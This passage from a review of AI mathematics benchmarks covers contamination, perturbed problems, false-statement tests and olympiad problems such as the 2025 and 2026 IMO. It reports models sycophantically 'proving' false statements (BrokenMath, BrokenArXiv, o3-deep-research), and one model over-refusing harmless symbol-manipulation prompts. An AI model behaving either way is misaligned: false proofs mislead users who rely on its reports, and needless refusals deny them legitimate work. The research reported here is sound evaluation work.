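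*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the dispute open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings. Whichever side is right, a model's score on an old test can rise substantially during training even when the training contains no information about how to solve the problems.

### Comparing old contests with new ones

If a model does much better on old problems than on new ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the old ones. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing a matching set of new problems called GSM1k. Several families of models did worse on the new set, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

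Organisers of harder mathematics contests already write new problems every year. The MathArena team tests models on each contest within hours or days of its release, too soon for a developer to train on it. Its public leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. Other researchers make new tests by rewriting known problems, but the MathArena team prefers entirely new ones because the same reasoning may still solve a rewritten problem.

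To estimate the inflation on AIME 2024, the team compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. They used human results to adjust for difficulty, since one exam might have been easier. For example, a model that would have beaten 90% of human contestants in 2025 should also have beaten about 90% in 2024. Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than this rule predicted. An early version of Alibaba's QwQ model exceeded the prediction by nearly 60%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest.

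This method needs no access to the training data, and it catches paraphrases and translations that a text search would miss. But it can't identify which problems were memorized, and it assumes a change in difficulty affects people and models alike. It would also understate the inflation if near-duplicates had raised the 2025 scores.

Contamination inflated scores on the 2024 paper, but the same data show that models also did very well without it. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, before that year's AIME and HMMT. It scored 86.7% on the AIME and 67.5% on HMMT, slightly above the top 1% of human participants, who scored 84.4% and 66.8%.

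### Turning to less familiar contests

Researchers can also reduce the chance that a model has seen a problem before by using problems that few people have copied. *EEFSUVA* (Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner, 2025) collects problems from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, along with a few from the works of the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold. It includes only problems with numerical answers, which are rare in these contests, so most exam papers yielded one or two at best. Each model had two attempts at each problem and got credit if either was right. GPT-5 solved 35.89% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none.

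These results are weak evidence about contamination. GPT-5's score corresponds to 14 problems out of 39, for which Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 52%. Khatibi and colleagues compare this score with GPT-5's 38% on the 2025 IMO, but the IMO score was a mark for proofs. They also looked for problems that need an extra, unusual step, so the set may simply be harder than the usual benchmarks. The problems were at least five years old, so the models could have seen many of them. Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the reasoning. They may well be right, but then we can learn little from a low score about how much familiarity inflates scores elsewhere.

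Khatibi and colleagues give an example of how memory can mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working on a game with coins in boxes, and its analysis of small cases conflicted with a formula that it attributed to an official IMO shortlist. It concluded that its analysis might be wrong and answered with a version of the formula. They report that the shortlist problem was similar to theirs but not the same, and that the answer was incorrect.

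### Contamination in the system cards of 2026

By early 2026, even companies that reported AIME scores had come to doubt the test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, which was then a year old, and says that contamination may have inflated the score.

Another method is to estimate how likely it is that the model memorised each answer, then recalculate the score without the answers above a chosen probability. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. Another Claude model estimated the probabilities, and Anthropic varied the cutoff from strict to lenient. Mythos Preview scored higher than the other models at every cutoff. The test was of programming, and the method would be harder to apply to mathematics. An easy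 problem may have only one natural solution, so a model that solves it without having seen it can give an answer that looks memorised. A model can also reword a proof it remembers so that it looks original.

The same summary describes a case where exposure made little difference. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. But Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on altered versions, and every other model also did slightly better on the altered versions. Finding a test in the training data is therefore a reason to check for inflated scores, but doesn't prove that they are inflated. For MMMU-Pro, a test with many images from textbooks and homework sites, Anthropic could not write equally difficult variants and left the result out.

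For mathematics, the card used the 2026 USAMO, which took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended. The model scored 97.6%. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the verdict on 58 of 60 solutions.

### Problems that were new when the models met them

Contamination can't explain results on problems that were not yet public when training ended. It accounts well for inflated scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but not for the gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO or the perfect scores in 2026. The companies that entered in 2026 had no opportunity to collect other people's solutions and train on them, because the problems were secret and submissions had a deadline. A result from a later, private test needs evidence that the model's training ended before the problems appeared.

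Very similar problems could still have been in the training data. The IMO's rules against known problems depend on what the team leaders and their trainers recognise, and the AIME's organisers also intended their problems to be new. A model may also have been trained on the kind of obscure journal article that Epoch AI had in mind. Searching the web for similar problems would help, but finding none would not rule them out, because developers don't publish their training data and two problems can share an idea but be worded differently.

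Success on a whole exam is much harder to explain by similar problems in the training data than success on a single problem. For a perfect score, the model would need to have seen a usefully similar problem for each of the six, including those that almost no contestant solved. Those similar problems would also have to help more than on the AIME, where a remembered number is enough for full credit. In a proof, the model has to adapt the old argument to the new conditions and justify every step. The less the two problems have in common, the more of this work the model has to do itself, until all it takes from the old solution is a general method that students also learn from past exams.

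## Tests that change the problem

A perturbation is a change that researchers make to a known problem to test what a model has learned from it. A solver who understands a solution knows which features of the problem it relies on, so they should look for a different approach if one of those features changes and have no trouble if anything else does.

### Changes that keep the method and changes that break it

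Suppose the original problem is to find the minimum of x + 1/x for positive x. The standard method uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, with equality only when a = b. The product of x and 1/x is 1, so their sum is at least 2, and it equals 2 at x = 1.

A simple change is to replace 1/x with 4/x. The product of the two terms is now 4, so the same inequality gives a minimum of 4, at x = 2. A model that had only memorised the original answer would still give 2.

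Restricting the original problem to x ≥ 2 is a hard change, even though it alters only a few characters. The sum is still at least 2, but it could equal 2 only at x = 1, which is no longer allowed. The solver has to notice this and argue differently. If 2 ≤ x < y, then

(y + 1/y) − (x + 1/x) = (y − x)(1 − 1/(xy)),

which is positive because xy is greater than 1. The sum therefore grows with x, and its minimum is 5/2, at x = 2. A model that repeats the familiar argument without checking when equality holds will answer 2.

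Simple changes can catch a model that remembers answers. Catching one that applies a remembered method where it doesn't fit takes a hard change.

### New numbers and new wording

The early tests mostly used simple changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K into templates, so that software could vary the names and numbers. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to a summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). For example, a problem about counting apples might include the detail that five of them were small, which can lead the solver to subtract five by mistake.

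*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) applied the idea to university-level problems. It collected 522 problems from the Putnam contest and produced variations of 100 of them by changing constants and variable names. Accuracy fell sharply on the variations. *Putnam-AXIOM* took the drop as a sign that many models relied on memorised material, but acknowledged that 100 problems are a fairly small sample.

The best evidence on olympiad problems comes from IMO-AnswerBench, the short-answer part of IMO-Bench. Its problems came from past contests, so Luong and colleagues rewrote them to make memorised solutions less useful. They renamed points, changed numbers, rephrased questions and inserted irrelevant details, partly by hand and partly with language models.

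Some of the disguises are thorough. A problem from the 2017 Austrian olympiad asks for the maximum of x + y + z, where x, y and z are positive and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The new version asks for the maximum of a + b + c, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and

a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b).

Setting x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b turns the new condition into 32xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)², which is the old condition with a different constant. Both versions can be solved with the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, and the answers are 4 and 8.

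The table shows how five models did before and after the rewriting, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

Luong and colleagues call the challenge significant and mention a gap of 11.2% for o4-mini, but their table gives 3.5 points. All five models scored lower on the rewritten problems, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Part of the drop may not come from memory, because some rewrites were meant to make the problem harder. In one problem about sets, they replaced the letter n with 25 to make a pattern harder to guess, then added a set of random integers and a function that had nothing to do with the question.

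A rewritten problem may also still be recognisable. On the proof part of IMO-Bench, o3 scored 52.4% on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO but only 15.1% on 18 problems that IMO medallists had written for the test. Luong and colleagues suspected that some models were overfitted to known contests. The new problems may instead have been harder, although Gemini Deep Think scored nearly as well on them (61.1%) as on the USAMO (69.0%). Google used IMO-Bench while developing Deep Think, however, so that comparison is not a clean control.

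By 2026, changes in presentation barely affected some of the leading models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing the order of the words or alternating the letters of two problems. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%.

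Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, not because it reasoned badly. Its safety filters may have misclassified these prompts as attempts to manipulate the model. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that unscrambles the text is left with the original AIME problem, which it may have memorized.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lost accuracy on variants of problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. The variants included renamed variables, irrelevant information and harmless typos. The published drops in accuracy are selected examples, so they show that such failures still occur but not that they are common.

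Simple changes to a problem now lower the best models' scores much less than they once did, as far as tests with different designs can be compared. The perfect IMO scores of 2026 also suggest this, since a new contest problem usually differs from earlier ones by much more than a few names and numbers.

### A test of both kinds of change

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) modified 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each, one with a simple change and one with a hard change, editing as little as possible and making sure the answer changed. A second annotator checked every new problem. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

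All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

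Simple changes to the problems made little difference to the strongest models' scores. A 2024 study that altered the numbers in MATH problems had found relative drops of 58% to 80% in older models, the best of which was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues saw the contrast as a sign of progress.

Simple changes to problems revealed one clear case of memorisation. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the public training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. After simple changes, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so its whole advantage on the training problems had depended on the exact versions it had seen.

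Huang and colleagues suspected that scores dropped on the hard versions because models had memorised techniques and used them without checking whether they still applied. They found almost no answers that copied the text of an old solution, and o1-mini did about as well on hard versions of training-set problems (79.3%) as on hard versions of test-set problems (77.4%).

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores no longer describe what leading systems can do. The experiment is still a useful example of how to check whether models are recalling techniques, and of how hard it is to be sure that they are.

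### What else can lower a score

Huang and colleagues designed the hard versions to require more advanced skills. Their annotators raised the degree of polynomials, removed helpful symmetries, and chose numbers too large for checking every case. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these changes make the problems more complex. A solver who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on the hard versions too, so o1-mini's fall from 95.0% to 78.5% doesn't mean that it had relied on recall for the 16.5 percentage points it lost.

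Even changing a number can make a problem harder. As Golikov and colleagues point out, a model may reason correctly about the changed problem and then make an arithmetic error. Long or cluttered wording makes the question easier to misread.

Researchers could control for difficulty by pairing each hard altered problem with a new one that takes equally advanced skills but resembles no well-known problem. If a model did equally well on both, difficulty would explain the drop in its score from the original. If it did worse on the altered problem, the resemblance to the original would probably have misled it.

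A human baseline can help establish how difficult the altered problems are, much as MathArena used contestants' results to compare two years of the AIME. Students who had solved the original problems would try the altered versions, and researchers would compare the drop in the students' scores with the drop in the models' scores. But students also misapply standard methods, so an equal drop would not prove that the models avoid this mistake.

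Researchers must also make sure that their answer to the altered problem is correct. Tests made up of problems that models fail are especially likely to include faulty questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that when the MathArena team assembled Apex, a set of contest problems that no leading model could solve, 24 candidates remained at a late stage, and closer checking eliminated half of them because of flaws. Huang and colleagues similarly reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with their answer.

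Scores can also appear to drop by chance, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model solves each version of a problem, original and altered, half the time. If it tries each version once, there is a one in four chance that it will solve the original and fail the altered version, even though the change made no difference. Repeated attempts at both versions show whether the success rate differs between them.

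Wrong answers can be more direct evidence of recall. In the worked example, an answer of 2 for x ≥ 2 points to the old method, whereas 7/3 would suggest some other mistake. Huang and colleagues looked for such errors. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12.

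In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, which gives 20 successful choices and a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12.

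The model solved the problem in half of 20 repeated trials, and only 30% of its failures came from going back to the original condition, so this case of recall is less clear than it looks. In another example, o1-mini had to find the smallest whole number that satisfied an equation. It correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both instead of just 10, as if answering the original question, which asked for all solutions. It made this mistake in a quarter of the trials and made no other mistakes.

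Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorised methods or goals accounted for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They looked only at problems where the model had solved an easier version, which made the old method easier to spot. The sample is small and the classification depends on judgement, but the results suggest that recall was a substantial, though not the main, cause of failure.

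The researchers also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, which made the old method more prominent without changing the altered problem's difficulty. Nearly all the models improved on the simple versions. On the hard versions, most gained less than 5 points overall. The example helped with some problems but misled models on others that they had previously solved. Some of these new failures may have been due to chance, but this pattern would be expected if the old solution both provided useful information and made the models more likely to copy it.

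### Asking for a proof of something false

A more drastic change makes the statement false. One could ask a model to prove that the minimum of x + 1/x for x ≥ 2 is 2, and check whether the response identifies the error.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses false versions of 504 problems from contests held in 2025. GPT-5-mini wrote a false but plausible version of each problem using its solution, and an IMO medallist refined the results and discarded the weak ones. For example, a USAMO problem asks for a proof that certain polynomials have at least one non-real root, and the false version asks for a proof that they have none.

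GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it offered proofs of false statements 29.0% of the time. The figure was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.4% for Grok 4 and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels in 95% of the cases checked.

Models accepted false statements more often when the original problem was too hard for them. Among the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it could not solve the original and 21.5% when it could. The lower figure is more troubling, because in those cases the model could prove a result that contradicted the statement it had accepted.

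Petrov and colleagues also matched difficulty when they compared proof problems with short-answer problems. For each model, they selected proof problems until its accuracy on the originals was within 2% of its accuracy on the short-answer set. Most models still accepted more false statements on proof problems, by up to 22.5 points, but DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fewer, by 18.3 points.

A model may fail this test because it can't find the flaw or because it goes along with the user, which is known as sycophancy. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the statement before solving the problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points, so it could already detect many of the errors. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well models mark university-level proofs, an expert describes how OpenAI's o3-deep-research responded when asked to prove a false statement in algebra. The model did all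 the work needed to refute the statement, failed to notice, and declared it proved.

The abstract of *BrokenMath* still named GPT-5 as the best model when the paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Results for newer models come from BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team's similar test, which uses altered claims from research papers published in early 2026. A model gets full credit if it rejects the statement or says it can't prove the statement, and may get partial credit if it corrects it without saying so. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports scores of 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4, 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

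These claims are far more advanced than olympiad problems, so these scores can't be compared directly with those on BrokenMath. But these scores show a large improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and a serious weakness in most other models as late as May 2026. GPT-5.4 had earned nearly full marks on the USAMO, where every statement it had to prove was true.

The MathArena team also tested how much the instruction to prove a statement affected the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on the 56 statements from March when it was told to prove them. When it was asked to decide whether each statement was true or false, it correctly rejected 60.7% of the false ones and accepted 81.3% of the true originals. Much of the failure therefore came from deferring to the request. But guessing would have rejected half of the false statements, so the model also had trouble recognising false claims.

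Asking the model to criticise and revise its proofs raised its score under the usual instruction from 13.8% to 34.8%. The models' main remaining fault in this experiment was trying to repair the proof when they should have rejected the statement.

### When a model passes

A model could answer 5/2 in the worked example without inventing anything, because checking whether the point of equality lies in the allowed range, and looking at the endpoint if it doesn't, is also a textbook technique. With enough practice exercises, the model could have learned both methods and how to recognize when each applies.

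Hard changes to a problem rule out the original method, but another known method often works instead. Many of the hard versions in MATH-Perturb require a general formula or a deeper theorem, which a model can also learn from its training data. Developers could also generate many altered problems and train models on them, which would make the alterations familiar too.

Passing a test that changes the problem is evidence that the model doesn't attach one fixed solution to each familiar-looking problem, and that it can tell when a method applies. Human contestants spend years acquiring that judgement. But a solver with a very large stock of methods could also pass without ever having had to devise a new one.

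## Recognising a known technique

A known method can solve a new contest problem. The IMO's organisers try to choose problems that nobody has seen before, but some school students must be able to solve them in four and a half hours with school mathematics. A system could therefore earn full marks through technique recall, which means recognising the type of a new problem and applying a method seen many times before. Testing the system on new or altered problems does not rule this out.

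### The olympiad repertoire

Contestants learn many methods by solving past exams. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), written by a high-school student in New York, describes how competitors practise on olympiads from the Netherlands to Indonesia.

Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO is a good example of what contestants learn. A blackboard holds 2,026 whole numbers greater than 1. Each move replaces two numbers greater than 1 with their greatest common divisor, and their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants had to prove that exactly one number greater than 1 is left at the end, and that its value doesn't depend on the order of the moves.

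A trained contestant looks for an invariant, a quantity that no move changes. Suppose the board held only 4 and 64, which are 2² and 2⁶. The moves turn them into 4 and 16, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 1. The exponents go from (2, 6) to (2, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 0), and their greatest common divisor is 2 throughout. The same is true for every prime and however many numbers are on the board, so the starting board determines the last number. Chen (2026) remarks in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* that this is essentially Euclid's algorithm, an ancient method for finding greatest common divisors.

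Another standard method is to substitute well-chosen values into a condition that a function must satisfy. Problem 5 of the same paper asks for all functions f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

for all x and y. If x = f(y), both outer expressions equal f(y), so the middle one must too. This means that y, f(y) and f(f(y)) are equally spaced, which is the first step towards the answer, f(x) = x + c.

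Contestants also learn extremal arguments, which examine the largest or smallest object of some kind, such as the smallest counterexample. They learn standard inequalities, like the one between arithmetic and geometric means, and how to turn geometry into algebra with coordinates. According to Epoch AI, language models often used coordinates in 2025 and worked through pages of equations that a student would rarely have time for.

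In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Evan Chen (2025) assumes knowledge of many standard techniques when rating how hard a problem is. Chen lists about thirty standard topics and techniques with a rating for each. Projective geometry is rated 15, for example, so a problem that is very easy with it but hard without it should also be rated 15. Chen quotes Arthur Engel, a German olympiad coach, who observed that earlier practice on something similar can make a hopeless problem easy.

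AI developers have given their systems similar preparation. In the announcement of its 2025 result, quoted on Willison's weblog, Google said it gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO.

### A problem that gives way to substitution

Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO, which Chen rated 25, was the hardest problem that Google's and OpenAI's models solved. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers. Such a function is "bonza" if

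f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)

for all positive whole numbers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. The answer is 4, and the proof in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, by Chen (2025), goes as follows:

1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it must divide n^n. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
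2. Set a equal to a prime q for which f(q) is greater than 1, and b equal to n. Fermat's little theorem, a standard result about remainders, now implies that q divides n − f(n). If there are infinitely many such primes, this difference must be 0 for every n, so f(n) = n and the bound holds. Otherwise, f(q) = 1 for all large primes.
3. In the second case, set a equal to any odd prime p, and b equal to a large prime q for which q − 1 is not a multiple of p. Then f(p) divides q^p − 1. If f(p) were greater than 1, p would divide q^p − 1 and hence, by Fermat's theorem, q − 1. It doesn't, so f(p) = 1.
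4. Suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = p shows that p divides p^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
5. Set a = n and b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.

No smaller constant works, because there is a bonza function with f(4) = 16. It equals 1 at odd numbers and 2 at even numbers other than 4.

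Every step uses a substitution, and equal values and primes are among the first things a trained contestant would try. Chen, who helped mark this problem, writes as vEnhance in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that he woke at five in the morning and had a full solution on paper by six. He normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within the four and a half hours allowed. Almost all the correct student solutions went through the same stages, and Epoch AI found that the two companies' models followed the same path with minor variations.

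### A problem that needs a new idea

Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO is much less open to this approach. The task is to find the fewest tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The natural guess is 4,048, which comes from leaving a diagonal uncovered and filling each side of it with 2,024 strips. The best arrangement uses 2,112 tiles. It staggers the uncovered squares so that 44² = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 grid squares wide, fit between them in a pinwheel pattern, and another 176 smaller tiles fill the edges.

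The solver must also prove that no arrangement does better. According to *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the shortest proof seems to use a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres about ordered lists. Writing down the row of each uncovered square, column by column from left to right, gives the numbers 1 to 2025 in some order. Let r be the length of the longest rising sequence in this list, skipping numbers where necessary, and s the length of the longest falling sequence. The hard part is to show that the arrangement needs at least 2025 + r + s − 3 tiles. By the theorem, rs is at least 2025, so r + s is at least 2√2025, or 90, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The total is therefore at least 2,112.

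The theorem and the inequality are both well known, but a solver still has to come up with the pinwheel and with the idea of measuring an arrangement by its rising and falling sequences. Creative problem solving here means finding these two ideas, since neither follows from a standard approach to tiling problems. A solver may find one without the other. *notes on imo 2025* (2026) reports finding the best arrangement but needing help from a forum post to prove that it was the best. Google's and OpenAI's models found neither idea.

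### The argument that the 2025 gold medals needed no new ability

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's two analyses of the 2025 contest, identified three things that make the harder IMO problems hard: abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject of the problem), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps in the solution). He thought Problem 6 needed a lot of all three. He described Problem 2 as a grind and thought Problems 3, 4 and 5 were straightforward. Problem 1 called for an insight, but the models used algebra instead.

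OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its announcement, reproduced in *openai claims imo gold medal*, that IMO problems require "a new level of sustained creative thinking". It compared tests by how long the best human solvers need per problem, which is about 0.1 minutes for school arithmetic, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. These times are better evidence of depth than of creativity, because a long series of routine steps also takes a long time.

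Before the contest, Burnham gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. After two models solved Problem 3, he concluded that it had been too easy to tell us much. His argument may look like hindsight, but other evidence that the problem was easy doesn't depend on how AI systems did. Chen had decided that it was too easy for its position before any student sat the paper, and he reports that the students ranked 9th to 90th all essentially solved five problems.

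Burnham also gave an example of a problem that would have been more informative, Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, rated 35. A snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains two. When the snail meets a monster, it must start again from the top, but it remembers what it has learned. The question is how many attempts it needs to be certain of getting across.

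The answer is only three. Once the snail has found a monster, it knows the rest of that column is safe, so it just has to get round the monster and go straight down. It finds the first monster in the second row. If that monster isn't at the edge of the grid, the snail can try to pass on the left. If another monster blocks the way, the right side must be free, because each row has only one monster. The case where the first monster is at the edge takes more care.

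Background knowledge is of little help with this problem. Burnham ran OpenAI's o4-mini on it 100 times without success. He reported after the 2025 contest that the public version of Gemini Deep Think, which was not the version that won gold, failed all six times.

Burnham did credit the 2025 systems with reliability, which he thought could matter well beyond mathematics, in fields where software can't check the work but people can recognise when it is good.

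### Did the 2026 problems need more?

The 2026 paper is a better test of the argument because several systems solved all of it. The June 2025 edition of Chen's scale has no ratings for that contest, but the students' marks give some idea of how hard the problems were. The American team, which came second, earned 27 of 42 possible points on Problem 3 and 30 on Problem 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). Australia, which came 28th, earned 4 points on Problem 3 and 7 on Problem 6, according to the IMO's page for the country. These were Australia's lowest marks, and Problem 3 was also the Americans' lowest-scoring problem.

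Problem 3 is a combinatorial game. Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and Xiang Yu then marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns to claim a piece, with Liu going first. Contestants had to find how much of the stick Liu can be sure of getting. The answer is

2^n / (2^(n+1) − 1),

which is 2/3 when n = 1 and 4/7 when n = 2. Liu gets this much by cutting the stick into pieces with lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2^n.

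Xiang's best reply is harder to find. Each player should always take the longest piece left, so two equal pieces go one to each player and cancel out. In the solution Chen gives, Xiang picks two separate groups of Liu's pieces with nearly equal total lengths. He imagines the groups side by side and copies the cuts in each group onto the other, which produces equal pairs and a small leftover. He then halves Liu's other pieces. Liu's lead is no greater than the difference between the two totals.

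The remaining step is to show that two totals must be close together. Liu's n + 1 pieces can form 2^(n+1) groups, counting the empty one, and every total lies between 0 and 1. Two of the totals must therefore be within 1/(2^(n+1) − 1) of each other, and Xiang can drop any pieces that the two groups share. If Liu uses powers of two, the totals are evenly spaced, so no two are closer than this. A full solution must also prove that no other way of cutting would help Xiang against that division.

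Part of this argument appears in the solution to Problem 1 of the 1972 IMO, where contestants had to prove that any ten different two-digit numbers include two separate groups with the same sum. There are more groups than possible sums, so two groups must have the same sum, and removing any numbers they share keeps the sums equal. Knowing this proof would have helped a contestant in 2026, but they would still have needed the idea of matching cuts, which turns a game about taking pieces into a question about sums.

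A more obvious approach, which was a common attempt, doesn't work. At each step, Xiang either halves the longest piece or trims it to match the second longest. Chen gives an example of a stick in five pieces for which all 32 ways of doing this leave Liu with too large a lead. On Problem 3 of the 2025 paper, by contrast, the obvious substitutions were enough to reach the answer.

Problem 6 of the 2026 paper is number theory. Each term of a sequence is the smallest number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants had to prove that the gaps between terms eventually repeat in a fixed pattern, which in fact begins with the first gap. If the first term is 15, the sequence continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, and consists of all the numbers from 15 onwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15. The pattern of gaps repeats each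 time the terms increase by 30.

The main idea is that only finitely many primes matter. For example, the factor of 7 in 42 is irrelevant, because any number that shares a factor with 18 also shares one with 42. Chen's proof uses an extremal argument, looking at the terms that no earlier term makes redundant in this way. But a solver also has to use the order of the whole numbers. Some of the contest's markers tried to prove a more general version that ignored the order, but that version is false.

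Burnham had wished for a somewhat easier problem with the character of the 2025 Problem 6, and Problem 3 of 2026 comes close. It requires little advanced knowledge, the obvious strategy fails, and the solver has to find a good plan for each player. The systems with full marks solved it, so the argument that AI succeeded only where the obvious approach works doesn't carry over from 2025 to 2026. Weaker systems often failed on this problem in particular, which also suggests that it required something the other problems did not.

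Marks don't show how the successful systems found their solutions, so it is harder to judge whether they were creative. A system could work out the answers for small n, notice that 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15 fit a simple formula, and guess from the formula that Liu should use powers of two. Finding Xiang's strategy or proving the general result this way would be much harder, but another proof may rely on more familiar steps than Chen's. Burnham's method of reading the AI proofs next to the human ones would help to settle how creative the systems were. The full marks alone are good evidence that these systems can combine known tools in an unfamiliar setting, but weaker evidence that they can devise new ones.

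### Proofs and constructions in combinatorics

Combinatorics is the part of olympiad mathematics where a standard method is least likely to be enough, so it is a natural place to look for a lack of creativity. *ComBench*, published in June 2026, contains 100 combinatorics problems from contests held between 2000 and 2025. All of them ask for a proof, and half also ask for a construction, meaning an explicit object such as a colouring, a tiling or a graph. A program checks the object, and an AI judge gives the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. If the object fails the check, a high proof mark is reduced.

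Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, with four attempts at each problem. The table gives the average results for the best four.

| Model | Proof-only problems | Construction problems: proof mark | Construction problems: valid objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4% | 72.3% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 68.9% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5% | 66.3% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
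| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8% | 56.1% | 62.5% | 45.2% |

The other six models scored below 25% overall. GPT-5.5 reached only 75.3% even when it got credit for the best of its four attempts at each problem. None of the ten models solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, although its solution had been public for most of a year.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving and constructing are separate abilities, and Kimi K2.6 is their main example. It scored almost 19 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the proof-only problems but produced valid objects just as often. When only the best of four attempts counted, it had the highest score of any model on the construction problems, 83.7% compared with 77.7% for GPT-5.5.

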